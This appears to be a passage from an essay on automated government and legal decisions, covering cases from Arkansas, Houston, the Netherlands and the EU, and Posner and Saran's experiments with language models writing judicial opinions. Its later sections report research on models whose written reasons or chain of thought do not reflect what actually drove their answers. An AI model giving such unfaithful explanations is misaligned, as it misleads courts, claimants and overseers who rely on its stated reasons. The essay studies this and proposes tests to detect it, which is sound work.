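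The new law also contains an open version of the dial that Osman and colleagues describe, because it lets a minister reduce funding for whole groups of supports. The government plans to use this power to cut average spending on social and community activities by about 16%, from about A$31,000 a year to A$26,000. This is equivalent to lowering $b$ in the Arkansas formula. The law excludes critical care, such as help with eating and washing, and Parliament will examine each reduction. Cutting funding openly is better than hiding the cut inside an assessment, because voters can see who made it.

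Van Toorn argues that if algorithms determine who gets support, everything about them must be open to scrutiny, including the rules and data their designers used. The Arkansas and Missouri cases suggest that this scrutiny is most useful before a formula takes effect. Outsiders studied Missouri's formula while it was still a draft, but they studied Arkansas's after thousands of people had lost hours of care, and it took a trial to find the worst faults.

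Australia still has time to follow Missouri. Before April 2027 the agency could ask two assessors to interview the same few hundred participants separately, which would show how much the ratings depend on the assessor. It could then calculate budgets for those people, have an independent panel read their clinicians' reports, and count how often a report contained a fact that should have changed the budget. If that almost never happened, the government would have good evidence that most people don't need the reports. If it happened often for one group, such as people with mental illness, the agency could continue to use reports for that group.

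## Can a machine give the reasons a court needs?

An Australian whose new budget seems too low will want an explanation, and the agency could offer three kinds. A general explanation describes how the system works. An input explanation shows which facts about her produced the result and how much each one counted. A justification shows why the result is right for her. Software has long been able to supply the first two, but a court also needs the justification.

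### A violin teacher's finger

Suppose that a car door crushes the left little finger of Elena, a right-handed violin teacher. The driver accepts the blame, and a program values her pain and loss of enjoyment. Its developers fitted it to 10,000 past settlements, so it predicts what someone with her injury, age, injured hand and home region would have received. Like Elena, the figures are invented:

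| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Crushed little finger | £12,000 |
| Under 40 | + £3,000 |
| Not her writing hand | − £4,000 |
| Region | − £2,000 |
| Total | £9,000 |

The account of the 10,000 settlements is a general explanation, and the table is an input explanation. Both are accurate and useful. If the program had her age wrong, Elena could point out the mistake and work out what it had cost her.

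But Elena still doesn't know why she should get £4,000 less for injuring her left hand. For most right-handed people, a good answer would be that they do less with that hand. Elena uses her left hand to press the strings, so that answer doesn't fit her. The regional deduction is hard to justify for anyone. Perhaps people in that region settled for less because few of them had lawyers, but that is no reason to underpay the next claimant.

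A judge might write that compensation should reflect what an injury stops a person doing, so Elena should not receive less because she injured her left hand. The insurer could dispute this, perhaps with evidence that she can still play. A defender of the program could reply that it treats Elena like earlier claimants, and that consistency is also a justification. That is fair if the earlier claimants resembled her in the ways that matter, but someone has to decide which ways those are, and the developers did not include her job.

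Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that better prediction can't supply the reasons a court needs. Even a program that accurately predicted a good judge's ruling would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision requires.

### A score that nobody could check

Houston's teachers had trouble getting even an input explanation. From 2011, the school district rated many of them partly on their pupils' progress in standardised tests, as scored by the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

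SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the difference's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. If 4,000 teachers were all exactly average and the errors followed a normal curve, chance alone would put about 90 of them in that band each year. A teacher would therefore have had good reason to examine a low score closely.

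SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes were possible, but would not promptly correct a score even after finding a mistake in it.

Earlier rulings entitled a teacher facing dismissal to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. In May 2017 the judge let the teachers pursue their claim that the secret scores denied them that right. He rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The case settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the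 court's standard.

The judge defined an accurate score as one that working software had calculated correctly from the right data. He treated whether it measured good teaching as a separate question. The district could therefore have met this standard by letting teachers rerun the calculation, even if the score was a poor guide to their teaching.

### Choices, data and assumptions

Less than two weeks later, the highest Dutch administrative court asked for more. The case concerned AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen an activity such as farming will deposit on protected nature areas. The Dutch law article *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018) explains that AERIUS allowed authorities to partly automate decisions under a national nitrogen scheme.

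The court held that the authorities had to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise, people affected by a permit could not check or contest it. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had overlooked this part of the ruling.

The word "choices" matters because a person can be asked to defend a choice. In Elena's case, the developers would have had to disclose that they chose to count her region and not her job. The most important dispute about the Dutch scheme was also about an assumption, not a calculation. In 2019 the same court ruled that the authorities could no longer base permits on the scheme, because it relied on future benefits to nature that were not yet certain.

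The Dutch government didn't think automated decisions needed new legislation. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, it said existing law already required agencies to give proper reasons, for example by substantiating their choices, data and assumptions.

### What the credit agency had to explain

The EU's Court of Justice was more specific about input explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect something had gone wrong.

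The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires a company to give the person whose credit it assessed an intelligible account of the result. It suggests that one way to do this is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

A company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the requester's interest in seeing it against the company's interest in keeping it private. A similar procedure in Houston would have let someone independent examine the SAS software.

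This right would have helped Elena. The insurer could comply by telling her that she would have received £2,000 more in another region, without justifying the difference. But once she knew about the deduction, she could ask a judge why the region should count at all.

### Language models that write opinions

A language model can write the missing paragraph about the violin. In Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiments, models followed the law more closely than judges did. The experiments also produced hundreds of written opinions, so researchers can compare the reasons given in them with the factors that changed the decisions.

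In the war crimes appeal, the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that an officer had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some participants received a real precedent that did not require this proof, which supported his conviction, and others received one that did. The officer had either shown remorse and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

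The biggest difference came when the precedent supported conviction and the officer was sympathetic. The model upheld the conviction every time, and the judges only 40% of the time. Yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 gave reasons that pointed to the opposite of their ruling, which the model never did. (The judges had only an hour, so they may be more careful in real cases.)

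The model looks less trustworthy in the variations that the researchers tried next:

- When they told it to take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer had a detectable effect on its decisions. It still cited precedent in 89% of its opinions.
- When they told it to apply one of five legal philosophies to the sympathetic officer's case, it upheld the conviction under all five. Asked to decide as a legal realist, who looks beyond formal rules, it wrote a less legalistic argument for the same result.
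- When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the officer's character did affect its answers. Its written reasons never mentioned this.

In all three variations, the opinions would have misled a reader about what affected the result. GPT-4o is an old model, and it worked from summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran repeated the main experiment with newer models, and in most reruns these also decided more like law students than like judges. Sympathy affected the decisions of some models that could read the full documents, though not always in the officer's favour.

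The newer experiment concerned a woman badly injured in a car accident. She would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law but $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped this kind of compensation. In some versions, a firm rule required judges to apply the law of the place of the accident. In others, judges had to apply a looser standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people had lived.

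Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, report that GPT-5 always chose the legally correct state and wrote clear and accurate opinions every time. Gemini 3 Pro also never chose the wrong state. The judges were right only about half the time, and they applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They seem to have avoided it more under the loose standard than under the firm rule. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deprive the woman of $500,000, but if so, most of them did not write that down.

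Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors, since the loose standard arguably let judges consider other connections to Kansas or Nebraska. So counting them all as errors probably makes the judges look worse than they were.

When the legal materials nearly settle the answer, as they did here, a sound written opinion gives the parties most of what they need, because they can check each step whether a person or a machine wrote it. Elena's case is harder. An argument about violins would support £11,000 or £16,000 about as well as £13,000, so she could accept the whole opinion and still not know where the £13,000 came from.

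### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt ($P$) through the chain of thought ($C$) to the answer ($A$):

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

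In unfaithful reasoning, the model goes directly from $P$ to $A$ without relying on its chain of thought. The chain of thought may still look convincing, and may even be good enough to support the answer. In Elena's case, a model might write about the violin but take its figure from a letter in the file in which the insurer offered £9,000.

Researchers look for such shortcuts by planting hints. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and to justify it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Models trained to reason at length disclose this kind of influence more often, but still not reliably. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which they mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

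Researchers can also cut a model's reasoning short, remove a step or insert an error, then see whether the answer changes. If the reasoning includes 12 + 3 = 18 and the model still gives the correct total, it probably wasn't using that step.

Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites work showing that models sometimes go on writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This is a problem for injury valuation, because a model can probably guess a plausible figure for a crushed finger without any reasoning. The written reasoning may be more reliable for a long calculation of lost earnings.

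*Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that also found frequent unfaithfulness in settings more natural than tests with planted hints. It also cites evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the text it shows the user. A court that receives only a polished report may therefore read the less reliable version. But much of this research uses test questions with known answers, so its percentages may not apply to legal work.

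### People rationalise too

The obvious reply is that people are no better at giving their reasons. The judges in both experiments seem to have acted on considerations they left out of their opinions, and the fingerprint experts who contradicted themselves had not meant to let the Madrid story influence them.

In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what motivates its decisions. But he also described a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they make them. Models learn from the public justifications, so they may reproduce what judges write but not how they decide.

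If a court needed proof that the written reasons had caused the decision, human judges often couldn't provide it either. But besides judges' stated reasons, the legal system relies on appeals, cross-examination and professional penalties, which can be useful even when those reasons are incomplete.

An appeal court mainly asks whether the judge's stated reasons are good enough, not whether they were the real ones. A judge who wanted to award Elena less because he disliked her would have to find a lawful reason, and might not find one. Appeal judges can examine a machine's written reasons in the same way, but the check is weaker because a model can produce an argument for almost any result in seconds. The reviewer must also be independent, since a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

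Cross-examination is harder to adapt. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* argues that questioning a programmer reveals little, because the result comes from the program's operation, not the programmer's own thinking. It also notes that American courts already use extra safeguards for eyewitnesses and experts, whose errors are often unconscious. For example, a forensic examiner who doesn't know that a confession swayed her can't admit it, even to a skilled lawyer.

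Cross-examination is better at exposing what an expert failed to do. A lawyer could ask a doctor whether he knew what Elena did for a living, and his answer might undermine his whole report. The lawyer could ask a chatbot the same question, but its answer would be newly generated text that might not describe how the model had reached the figure.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers can question a machine in a way they could not question a person. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the facts identified as decisive in a model's reasoning, then check whether its answer changes as that reasoning implies.

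Suppose a model values Elena's injury at £13,000 and writes that it made no deduction for her left hand because she plays the violin. Her lawyer could run the same case 25 times with a violin teacher as the claimant and 25 times with an accountant. If individual answers typically vary by about £2,000, the difference between the two averages would be uncertain by about £570. An average of £9,000 for the accountant would support the stated reason, but an average of £13,000 would mean that the violin made no difference, contrary to the model's explanation.

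Posner and Saran in effect gave their model altered versions of the same case, and found that it was citing a precedent that no longer affected its decisions. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first version when reading the second. They could only infer what influenced the human judges by comparing different judges.

The test detects only the influences that somebody thinks to vary, so Elena's lawyer would also have to try removing the insurer's letter. She would need the version of the model that produced the figure, with the same instructions and settings, and probably an expert to help her. Even if the test showed that the violin made a difference, it would not show that £4,000 was the right amount for it.

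A court could require the party using the model to preserve all this and pay for a reasonable number of reruns. For secret software, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* suggests that trusted outsiders could test it in private, much as American drug regulators test new medicines. The outsiders could look for general faults, but Elena would still need a way to test the facts of her own case.

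### Who pays for a bad reason

An expert who invents a justification risks her reputation and perhaps her licence, which may make her more careful when she writes the report. A program has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a person or company. Regulators could fine the developer, and courts could stop accepting the program's results.

These penalties might do more good than disciplining a single expert, because a developer can correct a fault in every future case. But they give the developer a reason to worry about the overall error rate, or about the faults most likely to come to light, and an unusual case like Elena's may not matter much to either. If a named expert has to sign the valuation, at least one person has a reason to check whether the program had information about the violin.

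In close cases, Posner would still prefer "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A judge's choice between £11,000 and £13,000 for Elena may be as much a guess as a model's. But the public can criticise that judge, and in many American states voters can remove judges whose choices they reject, a power they don't have over the company that trained the model.
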